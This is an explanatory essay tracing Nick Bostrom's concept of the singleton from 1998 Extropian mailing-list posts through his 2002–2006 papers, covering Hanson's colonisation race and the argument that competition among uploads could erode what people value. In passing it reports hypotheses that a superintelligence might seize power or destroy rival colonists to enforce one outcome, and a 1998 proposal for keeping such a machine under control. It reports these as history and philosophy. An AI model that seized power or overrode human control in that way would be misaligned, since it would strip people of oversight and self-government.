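# The Singleton: How Nick Bostrom Defined It, 1998–2006, and Whether the Concept Is Politically Neutral

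## The setting and the ideas the concept rests on

A singleton, as the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word, is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The term comes from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) counted a democratic world republic as a possible singleton, along with a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. Even a moral code could qualify, if everybody followed it and it steered society as a whole.

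It is odd to group democracy, tyranny and a machine under one word, since people care a great deal whether they live in a republic or a dictatorship, and much of political philosophy is about that difference. Bostrom grouped them because he thought they could all solve problems that need everyone's cooperation, which a divided world may be unable to do. To judge whether such a broad concept can be neutral among them, it helps to know who first heard the idea (a rather anti-government audience) and which other ideas Bostrom relied on.

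### Bostrom and the transhumanists

In 1998, when Bostrom was discussing singletons by email, he was a doctoral student at the London School of Economics. He received his doctorate in 2000, then lectured at Yale, and by 2005 was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He was also an organiser of the transhumanist movement, whose members want to use technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing. Bostrom (1998), in *What is Transhumanism?*, wrote that transhumanism rejects one assumption, that the human condition stays constant. Transhumanists often presupposed that changes as large as superintelligent machines or vastly longer lives would become feasible within about seventy years. He called this the Technology Postulate and insisted that evidence could refute it.

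Much of the discussion took place on one email list. Max More, a British philosophy student who had moved to California, and a fellow student, T.O. Morrow, started a magazine called *Extropy* in 1988 with a print run of fifty copies. The list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. The Extropians, as their followers were known, wanted more intelligence, unlimited lifespans and expansion into space, and most of them also wanted very little government.

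The sociologist James Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, traced this outlook to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. One of More's founding principles was "spontaneous order", the belief that free people trading produce order without anyone in charge. Hughes also reported an early 2002 poll of list members, in which 56% chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance" and another 15% chose other political visions, most of which also favoured a minimal state. More than 80% were male, and more than half were under thirty.

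Hughes wrote about the Extropians as a critic. He became secretary of a rival association and wanted transhumanists to embrace democratic government. The poll also came more than three years after Bostrom's posts. But by then More had softened "spontaneous order" into "open society" and denied that his philosophy had to be libertarian, so if anything the list was probably more anti-government in 1998. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who knew some of the members, wrote in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) that the vast majority wanted to abolish government totally or nearly so. One of his examples is Sasha Chislenko, a Russian émigré whose life under Soviet rule had convinced him that government was almost entirely evil. Bostrom later cited Chislenko's essay on the future of networked minds.

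A message from February 1999, headed *if we never sanction the use of force, why aren't we libertarian?*, illustrates the list's politics. Its writer was debating whether all Extropians were libertarians, and he conceded most of the argument to those who thought so. All Extropians opposed force, he wrote, and no community, however voluntary, "has any right to enforce its wishes on nonmembers". A singleton is awkward for anyone who believes that, because an agency with authority over the whole world leaves no one as a nonmember. In November 1998 another member, Peter McCluskey, had already suggested "Noncoercive world government" as a name for what Bostrom was describing, and added that the two ideas sounded odd together. Bostrom's reply of 29 November quotes his comment.

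Bostrom was not a typical Extropian. In early 1998 (Hughes says 1997), he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association for transhumanists of all political views. Its founding declaration disclaims support for any party, politician or platform. The accompanying FAQ, which Bostrom wrote with others, treats redistribution through taxes as a legitimate choice for a society and favours extending the rule of law to the international level. Bostrom was trying to keep libertarians and social democrats in one association, so it is plausible, though only a guess, that he also wanted a concept of world order that took no side between them.

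According to Hughes, the two groups also differed over danger. The declaration warned that intelligent life might go extinct through a disaster or war involving advanced technology. Extropians mostly dismissed such warnings or expected markets to deal with the danger. This disagreement matters more for the singleton than the party labels do, because anyone who trusts the market to handle a technology that could kill everybody has little use for a single agency at the top.

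The interest in global order was also older than the email list. *Cosmos-Politanism*, by the political theorists Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, traces the "world-making projects" of transhumanists from the early twentieth century onward. H. G. Wells, whom Hughes treats as a forerunner, expected that new weapons would nearly destroy civilisation and that a chastened humanity would then set up a socialist world government.

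### The ideas Bostrom borrowed

Singletons have in common that they solve coordination problems. When one person in the front rows of a concert stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too, and soon the whole hall is standing with the same view as before. Nobody behaved foolishly, but everybody would rather be sitting. In an arms race, two states likewise each build weapons because the other might, and both end up poorer and no safer. An usher can solve the problem at the concert, but states have no comparable authority over them.

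Public goods, which people can enjoy without paying for them or using them up, are a common source of such trouble. A flood wall, for example, protects every house in a village, including the houses of those who gave nothing, so each household is tempted to let the others pay. Economists call this free riding, and if enough households do it, the village floods. Bostrom (2002) applied the idea to the whole species in *Existential Risks*. He argued that markets and single nations will probably do too little to make human extinction less likely, because the benefits go to everyone, including all future generations.

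The fitness function, a concept from biology, is the rule that determines which types multiply. If a gardener mows a lawn every week, clover and daisies spread while tall grasses and poppies vanish. The plants themselves haven't changed, but mowing has changed which traits help them succeed. Laws and customs are part of what determines which human types multiply. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, mentioned the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control and whose women bear nine children on average. With modern medicine and food supplies, that conviction is very "fit", whether or not it is true. He concluded that a society strong enough to set the rules for everybody could decide, within limits, which kinds of being flourish. His argument that competition could erode what people value depends on this point.

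Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field. It would be as far ahead of people in science, practical wisdom and social skill as a pocket calculator is in arithmetic. An upload is a mind copied from a biological brain into a computer. Bostrom imagined technicians freezing a brain, slicing it thinly, scanning the slices, and running a computer model of all the connections they found. If this worked, the person's memories and character would exist as software. He was most interested in the possibility of copying that software for almost nothing. An upload that improved its own mind, using each improvement to make the next, might become superintelligent while everyone else stayed roughly as they were.

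Existential risk is Bostrom's term for a risk that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He arrived at it by sorting misfortunes by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable. A recession affects a whole country but is endurable, while genocide is not endurable for its victims as a people. Thinning of the ozone layer is global, but humanity can survive it. Existential risks are the misfortunes that are both global and beyond recovery.

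Under the second half of the definition, a political system can be an existential disaster even if it kills nobody. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that ruled for a decade as a horror from which humanity could recover, but he included a repressive world government that could never fall in his list of existential disasters. The paper that did much to make people think about global authority therefore also treats one kind of global authority as a way for the future to go permanently wrong.

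### Why the structure of world politics looked urgent

Transhumanists in 1998 were thinking about world government on a shorter timescale than most people, who would have put it centuries away if they thought about it at all. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) pointed out that computer processors were doubling in speed about every eighteen months, and argued that society was leaving its hardest questions about technology to politicians and the popular press, or to nobody. If molecular nanotechnology turned out to be feasible, he wrote, "almost everything will be possible", including uploading and machines of superhuman intelligence.

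Molecular nanotechnology, in the sense that the engineer Eric Drexler popularized in the 1980s, means building things atom by atom with tiny machines called assemblers. An assembler could make nearly any object, including another assembler, from a design and cheap raw materials. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability, and put deliberate misuse of this technology first, above nuclear war.

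Bostrom reasoned that self-copying robots the size of bacteria could eat or poison the biosphere, and that designing one looked easier than designing a worldwide defence against them. There would therefore be a dangerous interval before a defence existed. Inspectors would have little to look for during that time, because a nanotechnology workshop, unlike a nuclear weapons programme, needs no rare isotopes or large plants. Even after defences existed, rival states could start an arms race. Bostrom took from the physicist Mark Gubrud the claim that this race would be worse than the nuclear one because each side would always gain by building more and, in a crisis, by striking first.

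Ordinary diplomacy might not be enough. A hundred countries could ban the dangerous machines and be no safer if one country carried on. Holdouts could also demand payment for joining, and the bargaining could prevent a treaty that would have left every signatory better off. This is another case of free riding, in which the shared good is the protection of the biosphere. Bostrom concluded that security policy should move gradually away from national strength and towards an integrated international system. He also concluded that, if persuasion failed in an extreme case, a coalition would be right to use force against a state that refused regulation, even if that state had attacked nobody.

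The argument is strong if its premises hold, but it depends heavily on them. Richard Smalley, a chemist and Nobel laureate, argued that assemblers of the kind Drexler described were impossible. Imperfect treaties would be enough if defences came before weapons, or if one breach could do only limited damage, and Bostrom himself made this point about ozone-destroying chemicals. The argument also does not establish the need for a singleton, because strong cooperation among independent states might be enough to police one technology. Bostrom left open which policies would work best.

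Uploads raised a different worry, about population growth. In the 2004 chapter Bostrom estimated that a population of uploads might double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single upload would have more than eight billion copies after thirty-three days, whereas the world economy has taken about fifteen years to double in modern times. A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let them copy themselves freely would go bankrupt almost at once. Expansion into space would not help for long, since the territory colonists can reach grows far more slowly than a population that keeps doubling. Without a limit on copying, the population would grow until poverty stopped it, and a limit in one country would not apply to uploads in another.

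Members of the list also argued about whether planning had any point. Many expected a "singularity", a moment when machines smarter than people would make the future impossible to foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young member who wanted to build such a machine, saw no need to plan for what came after it. Bostrom (1998) disagreed in a post of 22 November 1998 titled *Singleton and programming*. He wrote that several futures might be possible, and that which one became real might depend on human choices made beforehand. On that view, someone had to work out the possible world orders while people could still influence them.

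### The texts in order

Bostrom's writing on singletons between 1998 and 2006 runs through five stages:

- September to November 1998: in a post to the Extropians list on 8 September, Bostrom (1998) defined a singleton, stated a "singleton thesis" and linked to a paper he called "bulky but very unfinished". In November he told the list he was still looking for a really good definition.
- April and May 2001: he presented an early version of *Existential Risks* at a gathering of the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, and a month later circulated a draft of *The Future of Human Evolution*.
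- 2002: the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published *Existential Risks*. Its appendix sets out the erosion argument in eleven steps and introduces the word "singleton" in the tenth.
- 2004: *The Future of Human Evolution* appeared as a chapter in Charles Tandy's collection *Death and Anti-Death*.
- 2005 to 2006: Bostrom wrote *What is a Singleton?*, dated 2005, and the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* printed its seven pages in 2006.

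The list archive shows that Bostrom defined the term in September 1998. The 2005 note could give the impression that the idea dates from 2002, because a footnote describes the note as a write-up of informal remarks from that year. The text of the 2004 chapter on Bostrom's website is a later revision that cites works from 2008 and 2009, so its exact wording may differ from the chapter in Tandy's book.

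## 1997–1998: the first definitions, on a mailing list

Before he had the word "singleton", Bostrom was asking whether all advanced civilisations end up alike. The question came from a puzzle named after the physicist Enrico Fermi: if the universe has so many planets where life could start, why has nobody visited? Bostrom discussed it in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, using a framework from the economist Robin Hanson, who also wrote to the Extropians list. The essay is dated April 1997, but Bostrom revised it that October and again on 19 September 1998, so some passages may be later.

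A civilisation could spread from star to star by launching a single self-copying probe, whose copies would fly on and copy themselves in turn. So anyone who thinks that aliens exist and chose to stay at home has to believe that not one civilisation among billions, nor any nation within one, ever launched a probe. Bostrom found this extraordinary, at least for societies that make decisions the way present ones do, but he saw a way it could be true. Superintelligent machines might arrive at about the same time as the probes. If there were a sound reason against colonising everything in reach, every such machine might discover it, and would then either seize power or explain the reason so clearly that any government accepted it. He called this the strong convergence hypothesis.

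The hypothesis requires agreement between civilisations on different planets and among all the factions within each civilisation. The agreement within a civilisation resembles a singleton. Bostrom described how a superintelligence that arrived after the first ships had left might enforce it by designing faster ships, overtaking the colonists, and destroying them or changing their ways.

Later in the essay he turned from aliens to humanity's own options. He suggested that the future might contain a few "attractors", end states that a civilisation slides into along a fairly fixed path. His illustration, which he admitted was somewhat ludicrous, has two possible religions, A and B, with roughly even odds of emerging. Whichever emerges inspires such zeal that it dominates its culture. Its followers use drugs and implanted electrodes to keep members and win converts. They take over the Earth,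 then start turning the cosmos into something like giant prayer wheels. The track hypothesis is that any civilisation roughly like ours has only one such path ahead of it, or a small number.

Bostrom argued that technology makes people better at fitting the world to their desires, and their desires to the ones they would like to have. If the influential agents share only a few of these highest-level desires, the world can end up in only a few places. He pulled some candidates "out of the hat", including the greatest total pleasure, the average of what present humans want to want, and annihilation, but endorsed none of them.

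All of this depends on somebody's values winning. Religion A gets its prayer wheels because no rival is left to stop it. If a hundred powers with different values kept competing, each might have to spend its resources keeping up with the others, and the world could settle into a state none of them wanted. Bostrom came close to this point when he listed maximal reproduction as a candidate and asked, in brackets, whether competition between value systems might favour it on Darwinian grounds, but he did not develop it there.

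The number of competing powers came up again in 1998. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, had argued that the singularity was probably only decades away. Hanson invited thirty-four people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the discussion then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks from 6 September, according to Hanson's introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In his own comment, Bostrom argued that people could predict quite a lot about the world after the singularity. If many independent agents were competing, people could use economics to predict some of their behaviour, though he suspected there might not be many. He then restated the track hypothesis, that the way to predict the future is to find out what the creators of the first superintelligence will value, which makes sense only if there are not many competing agents.

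### The definition of September 1998

The definition appeared on the list as part of a correction. On 7 September, Yudkowsky (1998) listed fourteen reasons why superintelligences might leave humanity alone in *List of Zone Barriers*. One was that they escape from this universe, and he said this included Bostrom's "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom replied the next day that the phrase could mislead, because a singleton might choose to have a "tooth-and-claw ecology" inside it. It could let its parts fight each other, as long as nothing outside could compete with the whole.

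He then repeated a definition he said he had already given, presumably in the unfinished paper he linked to. A singleton was "a power which does not face any external competition", limited only by physical nature and "self-imposed standards". The singleton thesis was that "a permanent singleton will form in the non-distant future". The idea must be a little older than this post, because Yudkowsky's post of the day before shows that at least one list member already knew some version of it.

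On this wording a singleton is any power without rivals. It could be a parliament or a machine, kind or cruel, and it could have arisen in any way. The definition is about as neutral as one can be, but the word "external" causes a problem because it requires a boundary between inside and outside. If the whole Earth in 1998, with its nearly two hundred quarrelling states, counted as one power, it would have been a singleton. As far as anybody knew, it faced no external competition, and only physics and its inhabitants' own rules limited its behaviour. Bostrom can't have meant that, so something has to make the parts into one power. "Self-imposed" suggests this, since it requires a self, but the post doesn't explain what would create one. The 2005 definition filled the gap by requiring a single decision-making agency.

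Rebels are also a problem for the definition. A dictator who rules the planet but fears a coup has no external competitor, yet his fear limits what he does, and it would be odd to call that limit a self-imposed standard. Perhaps he is not a singleton until he has nobody to fear. Or perhaps the plotters are part of the singleton, but then it is unclear what the dictator is.

The thesis went further than the definition. It predicted that a singleton would form in the "non-distant" future and be permanent, so a world government that broke up after three centuries would not have made it true. "Non-distant" may have meant decades. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* Bostrom gave superintelligence a better than even chance of arriving within forty years. By 2005 he was predicting only that a singleton would form eventually, which is much harder to refute. He gave no argument for the thesis in the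 September post.

### Efficiency, and a race to the stars

The word came up again in November, when Yudkowsky was debating with Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, whether a superintelligence would keep duplicate copies of its programs. Yudkowsky thought duplication was wasteful. He asked whether humanity really needed five billion copies of the algorithm for walking, and said that ideal efficiency would require a single entity across all the races of all the universes. Sandberg asked what the efficiency was for, and Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know.

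Bostrom joined the exchange on 22 November. He wrote that a singleton did not imply "a unity of mind", since it could contain many independent minds, including human ones, and that the concept had more to do with "global efficiency". In answer to Sandberg's question, he said the singleton hypothesis (he had now dropped the word "thesis") did not specify goals, and a singleton could adopt any of a large number of them. He was still looking for a definition, and hoped to finish it and his paper over Christmas. By 7 December he was also planning to work on a paper about how to control a superintelligence over the same holiday.

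To show what global efficiency ruled out, Bostrom cited one example, a paper by Hanson that many on the list already knew. Hanson had announced it there in March, and the July version thanks Bostrom, McCluskey, Sandberg and others for comments. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, wanted to replace astronomers' hunches about alien societies with economics. He treated space as a desert in which the stars are oases. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. A colony that waits longer can launch more seeds, but they arrive later. Faster or tougher seeds cost more, and many die on the way from breakdowns or from hitting dust. The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next region is

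G = R / (C × A)

where R is the colony's resources at launch, after the fixed costs, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the trip.

Hanson assumed that the first seed to reach an oasis keeps it, because nobody can enforce property rights over empty stars. He assumed that colonies choose their own strategies and that their values vary, or mutate, enough to produce many different strategies. He also assumed that technology stays fixed and that the wave of settlement travels long enough before meeting another one for selection to act.

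If each colony at the front delivers ten seeds to the next region, G is 10. A colony that leaves earlier, with half the resources, delivers only five, but its descendants still multiply and are now ahead of everyone else's. A lineage that leaves even sooner then overtakes them. This continues until G falls to 1 and there is nothing left to trade for speed. At that point, on average, only one of the seeds that leave an oasis survives to settle another. The colonies at the front grow enormously at each star and use all of that growth to reach the next one.

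This can happen even if nobody wants it. Colonists who would rather stay and build something lasting can do so, but they then fall behind the front, which reaches each new star first. Random delays also leave some colonists behind, and Hanson argued that these stragglers will hurry after the wave if they keep their ancestors' preferences. He compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. A region the wave had passed through would look quiet and full of unused resources, rather like the part of the universe we can see. Hanson wrote the paper to explain why the sky looks empty, and did not use it to recommend a world government.

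Hanson's analysis still supports Bostrom's case in one respect, because half-measures don't seem to stop the race. When Wei Dai, another list member, asked in March 1998 about enforcing property rights, Hanson answered that the front already moves at the fastest sustainable speed, so the resources needed to catch anyone who slips ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai suggested that rival regions would feel the pressure only at their borders. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, though he said somebody would have to work out a model. If he was right about the difficulty of catching up, Bostrom's superintelligence could overtake the colonists only with technology they lacked, which Hanson's assumption of fixed technology rules out. A singleton would therefore be better placed to prevent the race if it formed before the first ship left.

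But Bostrom claimed more than the model supports. In the 2005 note he wrote that, without a singleton, Hanson's model predicts a race that would "burn up our cosmic commons". In the model, though, the first wave of settlers leaves some resources behind, and Hanson allowed that slower waves might use them later. His condition for the race was also narrower than the absence of a singleton. He assumed diverse, independent colonies without property rights over new stars, and he left modelling coordination among colonies to later work. When he restated the argument ten years later in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate, which is a matter of degree. The distance between stops matters too. According to *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, Hanson's colonists make short hops over many generations,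 which gives selection many chances to work. Selection would affect settlers much less if they travelled very long distances in a few generations.

Calling the race wasteful is also a problem. Hanson's front-runners come to value staying near the front above nearly everything else, so by their own standards they waste nothing. The race looks wasteful to people who want to use stars for something else, but that judgment depends on a view about goals, which the hypothesis was supposed to avoid. Bostrom could reply that a singleton is efficient by the standard of its own goal. But then a singleton whose goal was the fastest possible expansion would run Hanson's race on purpose, and Bostrom's September remark about tooth-and-claw ecologies suggests he would have accepted this. A singleton would then rule out only a race that its members had entered by accident and could not stop.

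The November definition, based on efficiency, also covers different cases from the September one. A blundering world dictatorship with no rivals would be a singleton under the September definition but not under the November one. This may be part of why Bostrom kept looking for a better definition, and why in 2005 he settled on the ability to solve global coordination problems, which a singleton can have even if it governs badly.

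### McCluskey's objection

As an example of a goal that a singleton might adopt, Bostrom suggested letting humans and posthumans pursue their own goals without coercion, which was a shrewd choice for that audience. McCluskey called this "noncoercive world government" and thought the odd sound of the phrase "probably reflects the difficulty of satisfying all your desires".

Bostrom answered on 29 November that freedom from coercion doesn't mean getting everything you want. If people existed as uploads, a singleton could arrange their world so that they were physically unable to injure one another or steal one another's property, and no group could use force to stop others from joining whatever special communities they liked.

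Bostrom and McCluskey may have understood "your desires" differently. Bostrom took it to mean the desires of the people living under the singleton. McCluskey may have meant that Bostrom himself wanted both a world order and an absence of coercion, and would have trouble getting both. On that reading, Bostrom's opening sentence doesn't address the objection, but his example does. Governments coerce by threatening people who break rules. In the upload world nobody can break the rules, so there is nobody to threaten, just as a chess program doesn't punish a player for moving a rook diagonally. Most libertarians don't think a locked door coerces the burglar, either. Bostrom therefore showed that a single power at the top is compatible with a population free from violence, at least for beings made of software, but he offered no similar example for people with bodies.

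He didn't address who writes the rules. Making theft impossible requires somebody to decide who owns what. If uploads can copy themselves at almost no cost, somebody also has to decide whether they may, and an upload who disagrees with the answer has nowhere else to go. The libertarian who wrote a few months later that no community may enforce its wishes on nonmembers would object that not everybody had joined. The September definition has a further problem. If only self-imposed standards limit a singleton, the uploads are free only as long as it keeps to its own standard, and by definition nobody outside could make it do so.

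Bostrom also defends only one possible singleton in his reply. A coercive singleton could rewrite the physics of an upload world just as easily, making it physically impossible for its victims to resist. McCluskey's label fits the example but not the concept as a whole, which also covers coercive singletons.

In a post to Yudkowsky on 7 December, Bostrom proposed giving a superintelligence a moral system that valued human survival, together with a strong desire to live by it. Yudkowsky feared that any such rules would go wrong in unforeseen ways. As a safeguard, Bostrom suggested a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. In the same post he agreed that people who enhanced their own minds might "coalesce" into a singleton, and thought this could easily happen even if they did not all advance at the same pace.

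The democratic clause fits awkwardly with the answer to McCluskey eight days earlier. If the protection against force is a law that a majority can overrule, the uploads are safe only as long as the majority keeps it. If a majority cannot overrule it, whoever set up the singleton has put one principle beyond democratic control, which libertarians might welcome and many democrats would not.

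## 2001–2004: the argument that competition could erode what people value

In 1998 Bostrom predicted a singleton, but the only reason he gave the list for wanting one was to avoid the waste in Hanson's race to the stars. Over the next few years he worked out another reason, which applies on Earth as well as in space. People who enjoy music, friendship and jokes might one day have to compete with beings that only work and multiply, and the people might lose.

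In 2003, *Nick Bostrom's home page* still listed *The Future of Human Evolution* under "half-baked", beside an entry on singletons, which Bostrom described as a concept for "a kind of social structure". In autumn 2004 he told the SL4 mailing list, whose members discussed superintelligence, that the paper had been half-written since 2001 and that he had "now finally completed" it. Quotations from the completed version follow the revised text on his website.

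### The outline of 2002

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much further. A "shriek" is an advanced future with only a sliver of the good things it could have had, such as one under a repressive world government. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation arises and then slowly and irreversibly loses what people value. The erosion argument describes a whimper that happens because nobody is in charge, unlike the shrieks, which happen because the wrong party is.

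In the paper's appendix he outlined the argument in eleven steps, which he offered as a "suggestive narrative" and not as a proof:

1. Evolution on Earth led from simple replicators to humans. This is weak evidence about where evolution usually leads, because there is only one case and only a planet where evolution got this far has anyone on it to think about the matter.
2. Humans don't seem to be evolving much, but that is because biological evolution takes many generations.
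3. It is slow mainly because humans reproduce slowly, with about fifteen years at least between generations.
4. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost at once if they had the resources. They could also foresee where evolution was heading and change themselves in advance. Evolution could therefore become much faster.
5. The activities that people value may not be the ones that pay best in such a world. Agents who spend some of their resources on unproductive "hobbies" would be at a disadvantage.
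6. A type of agent can lose in two senses. Its share of all resources can shrink, or its own holdings can shrink until it dies out.
7. With nearly perfect property rights, the hobbyists would lose only in share. Whether that counts as an existential disaster depends on how much potential is lost.
8. Without such property rights, the hobbyists might die out.
9. The only escape may be directed evolution, in which society changes the selection pressures, for example by taxing the non-hobbyists.
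10. Directed evolution takes coordination, because societies that don't support hobbyists would outcompete the societies that do. It may therefore work only if there is a single independent agent at the highest level, which Bostrom called a singleton.
11. A singleton can contain many different groups and individuals. Whether one will form is an open question. If none does, and evolution does not happen to favour the activities people value, a whimper may follow.

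In the full version, Bostrom usually called the hobbyists eudaemonic agents, after the Greek word for flourishing. They keep their consciousness and spend resources on activities they value for their own sake. Their rivals, fitness-maximizers, spend everything on growth or reproduction.

Without uploads or something similar, the argument would be much less urgent. In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom set aside the worry that intellectually talented people were having too few children, partly because IQ scores had been rising and partly because human genetic change is so slow that other developments would overtake it. By the same reasoning, competition among biological humans would take too long to erode much of what people value, unless cultural change sped up the process.

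### Past progress as evidence

The full version starts with an optimistic view that Bostrom called "Panglossian", after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best. On this view, evolution produced minds, language and reason, and culture and technology then brought longer lives and greater wealth, so the future will probably keep improving. Bostrom accepted this record and was willing to call it progress, but he doubted that anyone could infer much about the future from it.

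His first doubt is that our past success may have been luck. Suppose that life starts on a thousand planets and dies out early on 999 of them. The only observers live on the remaining planet, and when they look back they see an unbroken run of success. Observers would see the same thing if life had flourished on all thousand planets. Our own unbroken run therefore can't show whether success was likely.

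This is a good reply to anyone who argues from the rise of intelligent life, but it applies only to the steps that had to happen before anyone could ask the question. People were asking where they came from long before the last few centuries of rising wealth and longer lives. Philosophers would still have been around to notice if those gains had never happened, so the gains do count as some evidence.

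Most of the paper concerns another doubt, that even if progress was almost inevitable up to now, it may have depended on conditions that won't last. Bostrom set aside sudden catastrophes and the possibility that life might become simpler again, because he wanted to show that things could go wrong while evolution kept producing more complex and more intelligent forms.

### Mindless outsourcers

In Bostrom's first scenario, some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, which he called modules, and connect them with parts of other minds. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more, and the standard spreads. An upload might rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of knowing arithmetic itself. Later it might rent a language module, and finally an executive module that reads its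 goals and manages its life. An upload that still did its own sums would be like a hobbyist who knits their own cardigans, and more productive uploads would gradually displace it.

At the end of this process the world might be full of structures far cleverer than any human, none of which can feel anything. Bostrom compared them to companies and states, which contain conscious people but which few people regard as conscious themselves. He also pointed out that a surgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain does no wrong to that part. He called a future made up only of such structures "an uninhabited society", with no one to enjoy its wealth. He thought a mind made of silicon could matter as much as one made of neurons, so he was not objecting to machines replacing humans.

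Whether minds would split into modules in this way is partly an economic question. If the modules needed a lot of adjusting to work together, a bundle about the size of a human mind might remain the cheapest unit. In a footnote Bostrom referred to the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why companies exist when they could buy every service on the market. Coase answered that finding partners and agreeing on terms has a cost, so it is often cheaper to keep work in-house. If combining mental parts from strangers is costly, minds might stay whole for the same reason. Bostrom saw no strong reason to expect this, since human-type minds might be the best design only for brains that cannot copy their parts or link them to other brains at high speed.

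The scenario also assumes that efficient minds could do without consciousness, and members of the SL4 list disagreed about this as soon as Bostrom announced the paper. Jeff Medina argued that nobody would gain by removing experience from the mind, since blind people are no fitter than sighted people, and that removing it from a highly intelligent, self-aware being might not be possible. Michael Wilson replied that the human brain is a badly inefficient design and that a mind without its quirks would always do better eventually. Medina's comparison shows only that vision is useful, and a camera and a good program might supply the same information without any experience. Wilson assumed that consciousness is one of the quirks an efficient design would drop, and he had no way of testing that.

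### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's second scenario, the fittest agents might still be conscious, but they would do repetitive tasks without a break to improve what Bostrom called "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". They would have no time for love, games, art, philosophy, parenting or sport. Humans have a taste for these things because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, or at least did not hurt them much, but that is no reason to think it will help in an economy of uploads.

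How bad this world would be depends on a view about value. If evolution favors hard work, it might also produce workers who love working. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters would want to know how the workers felt before calling their world a disaster. Bostrom thought the world would be badly impoverished even if they were conscious, because he valued the variety of their activities as well as the accompanying feelings. Many people would agree with him, but the erosion argument depends on this kind of judgment, so it gives a reason to want a singleton only to people who share some idea of what is worth protecting.

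### Why present conditions may not last

One objection is that people already live in a competitive world and still dance, joke and take holidays. Bostrom answered that humans are out of balance with their environment. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would give as much sperm as he could to sperm banks. Hardly anyone does this, because people evolved a desire for sex and a love of children, but no strong wish for offspring as such. Contraception has only recently separated sex from reproduction, and people have not yet evolved to fit the change.

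If technology and society stayed frozen, Bostrom expected human preferences to adapt. People might come to want offspring for their own sake, or to feel an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture could produce the same result sooner. Besides the Hutterites, he cited a study of Western women in which Roman Catholics had about 20% higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions, and university graduates had 35% lower fitness than women with under seven years of schooling. Beliefs and education were thus associated with differences in family size, but those differences may not last for the many generations that selection would need, since people change their religion and whole countries change their habits.

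The English economist Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that higher wages would lead workers to have more surviving children, and that the extra workers would push wages back down. Bostrom thought that incomes had risen for two centuries despite Malthus's prediction because people don't want the largest possible family and human children take many years to grow up. He considered this period an exception. Uploads could end it, because they would not need to grow up and those that wanted to multiply would soon outnumber the rest.

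He then considered the more hopeful possibility that art and play are signals, which future minds would keep in order to impress one another. Biologists can explain some of the extravagant, seemingly useless things that animals and people do as signals. A peacock's tail is a burden, so only a healthy peacock can carry a large one, and peahens have evolved to prefer large tails.

Bostrom gave three reasons not to count on this. First, much display in nature serves to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, future minds might have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. A bank already trusts a statement of account more than a Rolex, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would leave little reason to show off. Third, not every costly signal is worth having. Bostrom wrote that future signals might be more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song. The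 Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, held ceremonies in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

None of this shows that play would disappear. A sense of humour is harder to audit than a bank balance, and groups might still want to know who is good company. But Bostrom needed to show only that people cannot rely on display to preserve what they value, and he did.

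### Two ways of losing to a competitor

Bostrom uses "outcompeted" in two senses. In ordinary evolution, one type takes another's food or territory until the other dies out. But a eudaemonic population might also be outcompeted while surviving forever, perhaps without losing a member, if its share of the world's wealth fell towards zero.

Bostrom did not attach numbers to this, so here is an illustration with invented ones. Suppose that the resources of fitness-maximizers grow by 5% in each period. Those of eudaemonic agents grow by 4.5%, because they spend a tenth of their possible growth on living well. The maximizers start with 1% of all resources, so the eudaemonic agents have 99 times as much. Parity comes after n periods, where

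(1.05 / 1.045)^n = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln(1.05 / 1.045) ≈ 963

After another 963 periods the shares have swapped, and the eudaemonic agents have 1%.

How long this takes depends on the length of a period. At 5% growth, the maximizers double their resources about every fourteen periods and reach parity after about sixty-eight doublings. That is roughly a thousand years if a doubling takes fifteen years, as it has for the modern world economy, or sixty-eight days if a doubling takes a day. The second case is extreme, because uploads might copy themselves that fast but nobody could build computers and power stations at that rate for long. Still, it helps explain why Bostrom wrote that the "long run" could be quite short.

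In the example the eudaemonic agents also get richer. Their wealth multiplies more than two billion billion times over 963 periods, and nobody takes anything from them, so their falling share does them no harm by itself. It harms them once resources are limited, as they must be long before growth reaches that scale, because eudaemonic agents can't use stars that maximizers have already claimed. Bostrom compared the maximizers to a fire that burns through resources others would have put to better use. He added in a footnote that strict property rights might protect what the eudaemonic agents owned at the start, but the maximizers would get to most of the unclaimed territory first.

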